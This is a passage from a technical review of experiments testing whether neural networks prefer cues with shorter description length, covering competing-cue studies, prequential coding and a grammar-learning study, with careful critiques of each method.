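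Such errors would not reverse a large difference in the prior. If the prior odds were 1,024 to 1, cue 1 would still be favored by about 41 to 1. But one step on the LZ scale for seven inputs changes the prior probability by a factor of only about 11, even when a = 1. The evidence that training roughly follows the prior therefore supports predictions for cues whose prior probabilities are far apart, but gives little support to predictions for cues that differ by one or two steps.

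More data may not help as much as Pakman and colleagues' results suggest. In their experiments, each additional image ruled out some of the functions that still fitted. In a competing-cue experiment, every training example fits both cues by design, so adding examples never rules out either one. Which cue the network learns could therefore depend on the training method even when the dataset is large.

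If a network adopted the cue with the longer description, the prediction would have failed, but the reason would be unclear. The prior might have given that cue a higher probability despite its length, or training might have departed from the prior. Sampling untrained networks could distinguish these explanations if both cues were common enough to appear in the sample.

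## Experiments that set cues against each other and rank them by complexity

When an experiment has one target function, any other function that fits the training data competes with it. Scimeca and colleagues chose the competitors themselves by training networks on images in which four cues each predicted the label perfectly. They observed which cue the networks followed and explained the result by the cues' Kolmogorov complexity. The comparison is well designed, but the complexity estimates are much harder to interpret.

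### Four cues that always agree

The images came from DSprites, a collection of 737,280 pictures that each show one simple object on a black background. The pictures cover every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions. Scimeca and colleagues added four colours, then cut each cue down to three values, which for orientation meant grouping the angles into ranges.

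Four cues with three values each can combine in 81 ways. The training set contained only the three combinations in which all the cues agree. For example, every object with label 1 might be small, square, red and nearly upright. Position varied at random, so it did not predict the label. The test images covered all 81 combinations.

They trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network with five hidden layers; ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network; and a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They repeated the experiment ten times from different starting weights.

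All three networks relied mainly on colour, scoring close to 100 per cent when colour defined the right answer. The fully connected network and the Vision Transformer scored 33.3 per cent on the other cues, as expected of a network that uses only colour. ResNet20 also responded somewhat to the other cues, most to scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the competing cues, scale became dominant and the order of the rest stayed the same.

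Scimeca and colleagues ran a similar experiment on UTKFace, a set of 33,488 photographs of faces, with two values each for ethnicity, gender and age. All three networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, but less strongly than they had preferred colour. The networks labelled every image correctly when the three cues agreed, but no single cue accounted for all their answers when the cues disagreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had found another, unlabelled cue. A mixture of the three known cues could also explain the result. For example, a network that took a majority vote among them would get every image right when the cues agreed and score 75 per cent on each cue overall.

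### Estimating the complexity of a cue

To explain the order of preference, Scimeca and colleagues defined the complexity of a cue as the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest model that reproduces its labels almost perfectly:

K(cue) = min { K(f) : error of f on the cue's labels < δ }

No one can compute K(f) or search every possible model, so they used the number of parameters in place of K(f) and considered only versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels (the filters in each layer). They defined a cue's complexity as the parameter count of the smallest version that got fewer than 1 per cent of the training labels wrong.

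They also measured the size of each cue's basin of attraction, the region of weight space from which training leads to that cue. They started with a ResNet20 that followed one cue, added random noise to its weights, and retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on images in which all the cues agreed. A cue had a larger basin if it took more noise before the retrained network stopped following it.

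| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network that fits it | Preference | Basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.2K | 1st | 1st |
| Scale | 4.6K | 2nd | 3rd |
| Shape | 17.6K | 3rd | 2nd |
| Orientation | More than 273K | 4th | 4th |

Basin size matters because the explanation relies on the simplicity-bias bound: training should favour simple cues because more weight settings lead to them.

### How much the matching order shows

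The evidence for this explanation is good. All four cues predict the label perfectly and have the same number of values, so neither predictiveness nor number of values can explain the preference. Results varied little between starting weights, and the order held across three very different architectures, which suggests that the cause lies largely in the cues. The researchers estimated each cue's complexity by training a separate network on it, rather than inferring it from which cue was preferred. The resulting order matches the order of preference exactly.

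But this is only one match between two rankings of four cues, and a random ranking would match with probability 1 in 24. The ten runs and three architectures make the order of preference more certain, but they don't test the complexity estimates any further because they add no new cues. Almost any measure of difficulty would also put colour first and orientation last. That leaves only the order of scale and shape, which a random guess would get right half the time. A ranking by how quickly networks learn each cue might match equally well.

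The face images could have provided a second test, but Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate the complexity of ethnicity, gender and age. A random ranking of these three cues would be right one time in six, and random rankings would match both orders only one time in 144.

Scimeca and colleagues say that basin sizes largely follow the order of preference, but scale and shape are also the two cues that break this pattern. Their explanation predicts a larger basin for scale, yet the measured basin was larger for shape. This may be because they measured basin size as a distance in weight space, while the theory concerns volume, and the two can differ enormously in high dimensions. With 273,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1 per cent multiplies its volume by about 10^1,180.

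The estimate for orientation raises a different problem. A standard ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, so the network trained on competing cues was probably no larger than the one that failed to fit orientation. Orientation may have come last because the network could not learn it properly even without a competing cue. The failure also doesn't rule out suitable weights, because training may not have found them.

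### Parameter count and program length

The number of parameters measures how large a ResNet20 must be to learn a cue, which can differ greatly from the length of the shortest program for that cue. Rearranging the pixels of every image by the same short rule would add at most a short routine to any cue's description. A fully connected network would learn every cue exactly as easily as before, because the rearrangement only renames its inputs. ResNet20, however, detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, so it would probably need many more parameters to recognise shape but only a few more to recognise colour.

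Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, note that shuffling an image's pixels or encrypting it preserves all its information but makes that information harder to extract. They propose a complexity measure based on how early in a trained network's layers a simple linear readout can recover a feature. By this measure, in a convolutional network trained on photographs, colour detectors were simple and detectors for structures such as whiskers and insect legs were complex. This supports the view that colour is easy for convolutional networks, but the measure describes the processing in one trained network, not the length of a program.

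Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only with ResNet20, although they used the estimates to explain the behaviour of all three architectures. The scale is also coarse. The first three figures increase nearly fourfold at each step, as we would expect if the researchers doubled the number of channels each time. If so, "4.6K" means only that the smallest sufficient network has between 1.2K and 4.6K parameters.

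We also can't put these parameter counts into the odds formula as if they were bits. Even at one bit per parameter, the gap between scale and shape would be 13,000 bits, and with a = 1 the odds would be 2^13,000 to 1. The gap between colour and shape would be even larger, which would leave almost no chance of ResNet20 responding to shape. We can use only the order of the estimates. A prequential code length would at least be in the right unit, because it adds up the bits needed to encode the labels.

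### Counting straight pieces

Other researchers have run similar experiments using different measures of simplicity. Paren (2026) lists several in *Sometimes less is more*, including low frequency, a small number of parameters and low Kolmogorov complexity. He suggests that they all reflect the information needed to describe a function, and so will usually agree outside carefully constructed cases. Experiments that set cues against each other are such cases, and in some of them the measures disagree sharply.

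*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels as well as possible using that cue alone. Each synthetic example was a list of 50 coordinates. In a linear coordinate, examples with positive values have one label and those with negative values have the other, so one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the labels alternate across five regions, which takes four pieces, and a 7-slab coordinate takes six.

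One dataset contained a linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples to remove their connection with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. A wide network still relied on the linear coordinate alone when there were 249 slab coordinates. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, networks could learn the slabs with 100 per cent accuracy, which rules out the problem with orientation.

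They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. When the input has one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many irrelevant ones, training makes the weights on the linear coordinate far larger than those on the slab coordinate, which barely move from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) obtained a related result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but they defined simplicity bias differently, as dependence on only a few directions in the input.

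The number of pieces gives a description length under a code that lists every boundary. At 10 bits per boundary, a 5-slab coordinate takes 40 bits and a 7-slab coordinate takes 60. But because the slabs form a regular pattern, a shorter program could divide the number by the width of a slab and check whether the result is odd or even. The programs for five and seven slabs would differ in little more than one or two constants, so the cues would have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on one 5-slab coordinate and many 7-slab coordinates, the networks relied exclusively on the 5-slab coordinate. The number of pieces predicts this result, but Kolmogorov complexity gives little reason to expect it.

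Another of their experiments contradicts the description-length prediction even under the code that lists boundaries. They made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10 per cent of examples, so it could predict only 95 per cent of labels, while the 7-slab coordinates predicted all of them. Encoding the labels of those examples takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits for a training set of 10,000, while the five extra boundaries of a 7-slab coordinate add only about 50 bits. A learner that minimised total description length would therefore use a 7-slab coordinate, but the networks relied on the linear one. They reached 98 to nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training data, apparently by memorising many of the exceptions, but only about 95 per cent on new examples.

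Shah and colleagues also tested larger networks on images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 next to a photograph of a car or a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. The researchers could not count the straight pieces for these images, and treated the digit as the simpler cue by analogy with the synthetic data.

### Making a cue easier to extract

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used the term availability for how easily a network can extract and use a cue, as distinct from the cue's predictivity, and avoided defining simplicity. In their synthetic data, two hidden numbers each indicated the label with a chosen predictivity. They could amplify either number before mixing both into an input of 100 values. They could also make a number harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network, which they called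 nesting.

When both cues had a predictivity of 90 per cent, networks relied more on the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they preferred that cue even when it was less predictive than the other. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and much weaker in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

Amplification hardly affects description length. The rule for reading a cue checks whether a weighted sum of the 100 inputs is positive, and multiplying the cue by 64 does not change its sign. Reading the weaker cue takes somewhat more precision, because the rule must cancel out the stronger one. Nesting lengthens the description, because a program that undoes it needs the weights of the random layers.

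Hermann and colleagues separated availability from description length more clearly by varying the sizes of objects in images. Each image contained a non-overlapping circle and square, and the colour of each object predicted the label. The rule "use the colour of the circle" is equally long whatever the circle's size, but a convolutional network relied on the circle more as it grew relative to the square. When the circle was four times as prominent, the network was biased towards it even when the square was the better predictor. Description length therefore cannot be the only property that determines which cue a network uses.

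Their theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a simple rule for the trade-off, although it depends on several approximations. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of each label's average from zero. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue when that cue's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

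Hermann and colleagues set availability when they generated the data, so it could not depend on the results of training. Measuring availability in a model is less reliable. In experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label, so the measurement partly reflected predictivity. The measurement could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another one.

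### Parities of different lengths

Paren made cues out of strings of bits. Each cue's value is the parity of about half the bits in its string, and the network has to learn which ones. There are 70 ways to choose four bits out of eight and 924 ways to choose six out of twelve, so longer strings generally make harder cues.

Paren uses the length of the string to control availability, but the number of possible choices also gives a description length. Specifying one choice out of 70 takes about 6.1 bits, and one out of 924 takes about 9.9 bits. (A regular choice, such as every other bit, could have a shorter description.) The rest of the program is almost the same for both cues, so the difference of about 3.7 bits is known before training. With a = 1 and both cues equally far below the simplicity-bias bound, the odds formula predicts that a network will use the 8-bit cue about 13 times as often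 as the other.

The experiment with two cues did not test this. One cue always had eight bits and a predictivity of 85 per cent. The other had between six and twelve bits and a predictivity of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent, so the two were never equally predictive. Paren also arranged the errors so that whenever the more predictive cue was wrong, the other was wrong too. He scored the networks by their overall accuracy on test examples and did not separately score the examples where the cues disagreed.

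With at least 80,000 training examples, both a fully connected network and a small transformer learned to use the more predictive cue in every case. A learner that minimised total description length would do the same. A cue that is 90 per cent predictive saves about 0.14 bits per label compared with one that is 85 per cent predictive, so 27 examples are enough to outweigh a 3.7-bit difference in the cues' descriptions. The training sets contained thousands of examples, so that difference was negligible.

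A more revealing experiment set five short cues, each with a predictivity of 60 per cent, against a longer cue that was always right. Both networks fitted the 8,000 training examples almost perfectly, but in most settings they did not use the perfect cue once it had ten or more bits. Both could learn a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples when it was the only cue, so the weaker cues seem to have interfered. Description length would again favour the perfect cue, since specifying its relevant bits takes fewer than 12 bits, whereas encoding the labels from the five weak cues would take more than 6,800.

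Paren's parities are the only cues in these four studies whose difference in complexity converts directly into bits, but he never tested two parities that were equally predictive.

| Study | Cues | Measure of simplicity | Fixed before training? | Is it a description length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that fits the cue | No, it requires training a network on each cue | No |
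| Shah and colleagues | Linear and slab coordinates; digits and photographs | Number of straight pieces in the boundary | Yes for coordinates; assumed for images | Only under a code that lists every boundary |
| Hermann and colleagues | Two hidden numbers; colours of a circle and a square | Amplification, nesting or size in the image | Yes | No |
| Paren | Parities of bit strings | Length of the string | Yes | Not itself, but the number of possible parities gives one |

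## Studies that measure description length with the learner itself

A network's predictions convert directly into bits, unlike parameter counts or numbers of straight pieces. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a sender can encode a label of probability p in about −log2 p bits. Several studies have used this to measure a cue's description length with the same kind of network whose choice the length is meant to explain. The resulting code lengths match the networks' choices well, partly because of how they are measured.

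### Two ways to count the bits

Suppose Alice has a set of images with their labels, and Bob has only the images. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With a two-part code, she first sends a model θ, which takes L(θ) bits, and then sends the labels using the model's probabilities. She chooses the model that minimises the total:

L(θ) − log2 Q_θ(y | x)

Here Q_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to all the labels y, given the images x. A model with a longer description reduces the total length only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds.

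Alice would need a way to write a neural network's weights as bits, and the theory does not provide one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a hypothesis can be short under one code and very long under another.

A prequential code avoids this choice because Alice never sends the model. She and Bob agree in advance on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the order of the images. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train their copies of the network on that label, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the second label with the new probabilities. They continue until Bob has every label.

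The arithmetic is easier to follow with a simple learner, a program that counts labels by colour. After *a* red objects labelled A and *b* labelled B, it gives the next red object a probability of (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2) of being an A. It does the same for blue objects. Suppose that red objects are always A and blue objects are always B.

| Image | Label | Probability of that label | Cost in bits |
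|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | A | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Blue circle | B | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Red square | A | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Red circle | A | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Blue square | B | 2/3 | 0.58 |

The five labels take about 3.6 bits. If the labels followed shape instead, with A for circles and B for squares, the probabilities would be 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The same program would then use about 6.2 bits, more than the 5 bits it takes to send the labels uncompressed.

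Bob ends up with the same tallies as Alice, although she never sent them. Encoding the five colour labels with those final tallies would have taken only 1.8 bits. The regret is the difference between the actual code length and this figure. It is also about 1.8 bits here, and researchers use it to estimate the description length of the trained model.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that this interpretation is only a heuristic, because every bit Alice sends encodes a label rather than the model. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of its weights under a particular code. That code gives short codewords to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce, so it also depends on the learner.

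*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) scores the final model on new examples instead of the training labels, which can change the estimate. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 random binary labels. Sending them takes at least about 1,000 bits, because earlier labels do not help to predict later ones. Encoding the training labels with the final network takes almost no bits, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. New random labels would still take about one bit each, so the paper's estimate is close to zero. If a cue is always right and the network learns it completely, encoding either set of labels with the final model takes almost no bits, and the two estimates agree.

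Prequential codes can be very short. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used one to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits. This was about 2 per cent of the uncompressed length and a sixth of the length of their variational code, which includes bits for the weights.

### Rival rules and tiny training sets

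Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, applied prequential coding to networks that read one string of symbols and write another. They designed four tasks, each with so few training examples that at least two simple rules fitted the examples perfectly.

| Task | Example of training data | Rival rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | Ten a's become ten b's | Write one b for each a, or always write ten b's |
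| Add or multiply | Five a's become ten b's | Add five, double the number, or always write ten b's |
| Hierarchical or linear | aaaabaaaa becomes b | Copy the middle symbol, or copy the fifth symbol |
| Compose or memorise | "thrice" followed by a symbol becomes three copies of it | Write three copies of a new symbol too, or only one |

They tested a Transformer, a convolutional network and two LSTMs, one with an attention mechanism for looking back at particular input symbols. They trained each network with 100 random seeds and recorded the share of runs that followed a given rule perfectly on the test inputs.

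To measure a rule's code length, they treated the training data as already sent and encoded the outputs that the rule gives for the test inputs. They sent these outputs in small blocks, retraining the network from the same starting weights after each block. They measured the lengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The results for the hierarchical and linear rules were as follows.

| Network | Runs following the hierarchical rule | Runs following the linear rule | Code length, hierarchical | Code length, linear |
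|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.04 | 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.32 | 57.20 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.84 | 35.04 |

In every row, more runs followed the rule with the shorter code. The Transformer's code was 30 nats shorter for the hierarchical rule, while the convolutional network's was 203 nats shorter for the linear one. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so a difference in predictivity cannot explain the reversal. Ranking the rules by program length cannot explain it either, because no single ranking matches both networks.

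The length of the training example also mattered. When the LSTM without attention was trained on ten a's becoming ten b's, its code was shorter for memorising than for counting (48.67 nats against 88.27). With twenty a's, its code was shorter for counting (2.49 against 55.67), and with forty, all 100 runs counted perfectly. As a program, "always write twenty b's" is only about one bit longer than "always write ten b's", and the counting rule does not change. Program length could therefore explain the reversal only if the lengths of the two rules were within about a bit of each other.

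Code lengths can show a preference that the share of perfect runs does not. With twenty a's, only 7 per cent of runs counted perfectly, although code lengths were clearly shorter for counting. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also tested the networks on SCAN, a larger task in which a network translates commands into sequences of movements. The LSTM without attention got almost no test sequences entirely right under either the compositional or the memorising rule, but it encoded the compositional answers in 8,300 nats and the memorised ones in 45,000.

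Changing the number of layers or their size reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, mattered more for the LSTMs. On the counting task with forty a's, dropout changed the preference of the LSTM without attention from memorising to counting.

### When the code length is the network's own answer

The agreement between code lengths and behaviour is less informative than it looks. If Alice sends all the test outputs in a single block after the training data, she encodes every one with the network trained on the ambiguous examples, so the code length is that network's loss on the rule's answers.

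For example, suppose a trained network is tested on 20 inputs with two possible labels each, and it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the linear rule's label every time. It then takes about 0.3 bits in total to encode the linear rule's answers using the network's probabilities. If the hierarchical rule gives the opposite label each time, it takes about 133 bits to encode its answers. The difference is only another way of expressing that the network follows the linear rule.

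Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out this connection. Their smaller blocks add information, because after the first block the network has also trained on some of the rule's answers, so the remaining code length depends on how quickly it learns the rule. But the code length of the first block still comes from the network whose preference is in question. If that network already gives a rule's answers with near certainty, the code length for that rule will usually be close to zero, as it was for the convolutional network and the linear rule.

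Kharitonov and Chaabouni mostly treat description length as a sensitive measure of a network's preferences, and their results support this use. They also conclude that a network is more likely to follow the alternative with the shorter description, in line with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. Their experiment gives little support to this conclusion, because the description lengths partly reflect which alternative the network followed.

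### Measuring each cue on its own

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring each cue's code length in a separate training run, before the cues compete. Lovering, Jha and colleagues did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), with a small LSTM that classified sequences of ten numbers. One cue was always whether the sequence contained a 2. The other defined the correct label, and they tried four versions of it.

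| Rule that defines the label | Code length in kilobits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

The code length for "contains a 2" was about 0.4 kilobits. Each of these rules takes about one line of ordinary code, but their prequential lengths differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The two longest exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send the 200,000 labels uncompressed. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the classifiers trained on the small early blocks.

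They then trained the LSTM on data in which both cues were present or both absent, and in further runs replaced some of these examples with sequences that contained a 2 but had the opposite label. When the correct rule was "contains a 1", replacing 0.1 per cent of the examples was enough to eliminate errors on the test sequences. When the correct rule compared the first and last numbers, the network failed to learn it even if a large share of the examples contradicted the other cue. The cue with the relatively shorter code had the advantage whatever share of examples they replaced, even when they replaced none and both cues fitted all the data.

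Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, using 20 pairs of cues about grammar and wording. They used a method that Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) for measuring how much effort it takes to read a property from a model's internal representations. For a pretrained model, a cue's code length therefore depends partly on what the model learned earlier.

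Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the intended cue was present and negatively when it was absent. The intended cue might be a rating above 6 out of 10, for example, and the second cue the word "review" in front of the rating. In one version, the two cues always appeared together in training. The shorter the intended cue's code was relative to the other's, the more reward the model earned on test prompts that contained only one of them.

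This version has the form of a competing-cue design because the cues were equally predictive and their code lengths came from separate measurements. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither cue, so the result applies only to runs that learned this basic part of the task.

### Predicting when a network switches cues

Marty and colleagues tried to predict how much training data a network needs before it switches from a simple cue to a more accurate one. Their network classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. The images also differed in colour, and green meant a low digit in one group of images (an "environment") but a high digit in the other.

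In their first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label 75 per cent of the time, while the digit predicted it perfectly. Encoding a label with the help of colour therefore takes about 0.81 bits, and with the help of the digit it ideally takes none. If the model for the digit is longer, it has the shorter total once the number of training examples N exceeds

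N = (L_digit − L_colour) / 0.81

For instance, an extra 2,000 bits of model would pay for itself after about 2,500 examples.

The second scenario used equal numbers of images from the two environments, which made colour useless by itself, and the digit predicted the label correctly only 85 per cent of the time. Each image also carried a watermark, a column of 32 pixels showing one of its environment's 50 random patterns. The watermark identified the environment, and therefore which label each colour indicated. A network that memorised the patterns could combine the watermark with the colour and be right every time, but the theory predicts that a network will rely on the digit until it has enough data to justify the longer model.

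Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each model by shuffling every property of the images except the cue of interest, then training new networks on larger and larger samples. The estimate is the area between the curve of test loss against sample size and the final level of that curve, so a cue that the network learns from few examples gets a short description. They also included partly trained models as candidates, because a network that recognises only crude shapes has a shorter description than one that classifies digits well.

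They then trained networks on the original images and shuffled each cue at test time to see how much accuracy fell. The switch was the training-set size at which shuffling the second cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976 and lay close to the line of equality.

This is strong quantitative evidence for a theory of when accuracy outweighs simplicity. It is weaker evidence about equally predictive cues. The theory predicts no switch for them, and Marty and colleagues did not test them. Many of the settings also differed in how predictive the cues were, and these differences move the predicted and observed switch together even if the estimated lengths are wrong by a constant factor. However, such an error would also move the points away from the line of equality.

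All the results come from one small, fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Marty and colleagues explain that larger tests would take a great deal of computation, because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. They acknowledge that their candidate models each rely on a separate set of cues. Real tasks often have several partly predictive cues that interact, and a network may blend them. Even in these experiments, the networks shifted gradually from one cue to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

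### Is the prediction circular?

Marty and colleagues state that a simple model, on their measure, is one that a network learns quickly. A critic could object that the prediction then has little to do with description length, because "networks adopt the simpler cue" would mean that networks adopt the cue they learn from fewer examples when each cue is available alone.

That statement could still be false, because two cues share the same weights when a network trains on both. One could interfere with the other, or the network could settle on a mixture that you wouldn't expect from either learning curve. The studies that measured each cue separately therefore discovered something about learning curves, and it is useful to engineers who want to know which shortcut a network will take. But Lovering and colleagues found similar trends when they replaced the code length with a measure based on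 validation loss, so their prediction does not depend on the coding interpretation.

Defenders of the measure can answer that every description length is relative to some code, including Kolmogorov and Lempel-Ziv complexity. Donoway and colleagues accordingly describe prequential length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. Marty and colleagues note that a learner may contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task, and this knowledge shortens some descriptions.

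The tallying program needed 3.6 bits for the colour labels and 6.2 for the shape labels. A program that tallies labels by shape would instead need 6.2 bits for the colour labels and 3.6 for the shape labels. The order of the two cues therefore depends on the program, and neither program gives the true order. The invariance theorem does not settle the order, because it limits disagreement only between universal computers.

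Prequential length still gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because anyone with the images, the training program and its random seed can decode Alice's message. Given the images, the labels' Kolmogorov complexity is at most about the prequential length plus the length of the training program. So if a network learns a cue from very few examples, the cue's labels have a description not much longer than the training program.

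A rule with a short description can still have a long learner-based code, as Paren's experiments with parities illustrate. About ten bits are enough to specify the relevant bits of his longer parities, but if a network needs 5,000 examples to learn one, encoding the labels will take roughly 5,000 bits before the network can predict them. A learner-based code could therefore explain why his networks often ignored a perfect cue in favour of several weak ones. Paren did not measure prequential lengths, so this remains a conjecture.

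### Every learner favours something short

Sterkenburg gives a more general reason to separate what is simple from what a learner picks up easily. He examines Solomonoff's theory, which combines all computable hypotheses to predict the next item in a sequence and can be read as giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Researchers sometimes cite the theory to explain why a simplicity bias helps neural networks generalise.

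His argument begins with a proof that he traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a binary sequence by always choosing the next digit to be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence follows a definite rule, but the predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half.

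In a prequential code, this means that every label in the sequence takes at least one bit to encode. A million labels would take at least a million bits, even though the training software plus a few extra lines of code could generate them all. So for every learner that runs on a computer, there are some patterns that a short program can generate but the learner will never learn.

The proof does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no computer can run it exactly, but for the same reason its guarantees do not carry over to any real learner. Sterkenburg adds that the ideal predictor is reliable because it gives every hypothesis some weight, not because it prefers short programs. If a mixture of hypotheses gives hypothesis i a starting weight of w(i), the mixture's total extra loss compared with that hypothesis is at most −log2 w(i) bits. A weight of 1/1,024 limits the extra loss to 10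 bits, whether the hypothesis got that weight for having a short program or for some other reason.

Every description length is relative to some code, but defending a prediction on these grounds makes it harder to refute. Even if a network always relied on the cue with the longer program, that cue would have the shorter description under some code. Measuring the cues separately prevents researchers from picking that code after seeing the result, but it doesn't explain why one cue is quicker to learn.

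Sterkenburg applies the same reasoning to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who found that a network's prior resembles one based on Lempel-Ziv compression. He calls this finding "interesting and possibly significant", but sees little value in treating that prior as a substitute for a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks they have identified one particular bias, and that the next task is to find out which kinds of data it suits.

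Marty and colleagues' watermarks allow a partial check with a code that does not involve a network. With K patterns per environment, listing which patterns belong to which environment takes log2 of the number of ways to divide 2K patterns into two equal banks, which is 1 bit for K = 1, about 96 bits for K = 50 and about 196 bits for K = 100. The patterns are assigned at random, so the division usually has no much shorter description. Enlarging the banks therefore lengthened the description by a known amount without changing how well the watermark and colour together predicted the label. The theory predicts that larger banks delay the switch away from the digit, and the observed switches followed the predictions closely. No similar calculation exists for the handwritten digit, so the experiment can show the effect of lengthening one cue's description but cannot compare the description lengths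 of the two cues.

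## Why the two kinds of experiment have seldom been combined

A direct test of the prediction needs two cues that fit the training labels equally well, a description length for each cue that does not depend on training a network, and a record of which cue the network adopts. Twelve searches in December 2026 found one study, from 2024, that comes close. Ten of the searches covered the preprint server arXiv, five of them restricted to 2025 and 2026, and two covered the wider web. A usage limit cut the search short, so there may be other such studies.

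### Two grammars for the same sentences

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers only on sentences that fit two rules of verb agreement, such as "my zebra by the yak swims". Under the hierarchical rule, a verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule, it agrees with the nearest noun. After "my zebra by the yaks", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim".

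The researchers wrote a grammar by hand for each rule. The hierarchical one is a context-free grammar, which builds sentences from nested phrases, and the linear one is a regular grammar, which adds one word at a time from left to right. To measure a grammar's length, they treated writing it as a series of random choices, such as how many kinds of phrase to have and how many ways to expand each one. The negative logarithm of the probability of those choices gives a code length without using a neural network. They then added the length of the code needed to list the training set's sentence patterns using the grammar. A pattern is a sequence such as determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb.

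They did this for a diverse training set with 120 patterns and a small one with 12, each of which supplied 50,000 sentences. For comparison, they measured a flat grammar, which lists the patterns, and a one-state grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other. The lengths below are in nats.

| Grammar | Diverse set: grammar | Diverse set: patterns | Diverse set: total | Small set: grammar | Small set: patterns | Small set: total |
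|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | 1,006 | 169 | 34 | 203 |
| Linear | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 190 | 30 | 220 |
| Flat | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 281 | 30 | 311 |
| One-state | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | 51 | 121 | 172 |

Networks trained on the diverse set followed the hierarchical rule for nearly 100 per cent of the main verbs in the test sentences. Making every verb agree with the first noun would produce the same main verbs, but that shortcut gets all the verbs right in only 33 per cent of cases, and the networks did much better. Networks trained on the small set chose the hierarchical verb about half the time. Varying the number of layers from 2 to 12 did not produce a preference for it.

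The result for the diverse set agrees with the prediction, but the result for the small set doesn't if we compare only the two cues. The hierarchical grammar is shorter there too, and its total is 17 nats lower, so a Bayesian learner choosing between the two would favour it by about 24 million to 1. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the one-state grammar has the lowest total on the small set. A network that had adopted it would ignore agreement and get half the verbs right, even on the kinds of sentence it was trained on. That seems unlikely, since networks trained on the diverse set got nearly all the verbs right on familiar kinds of sentence.

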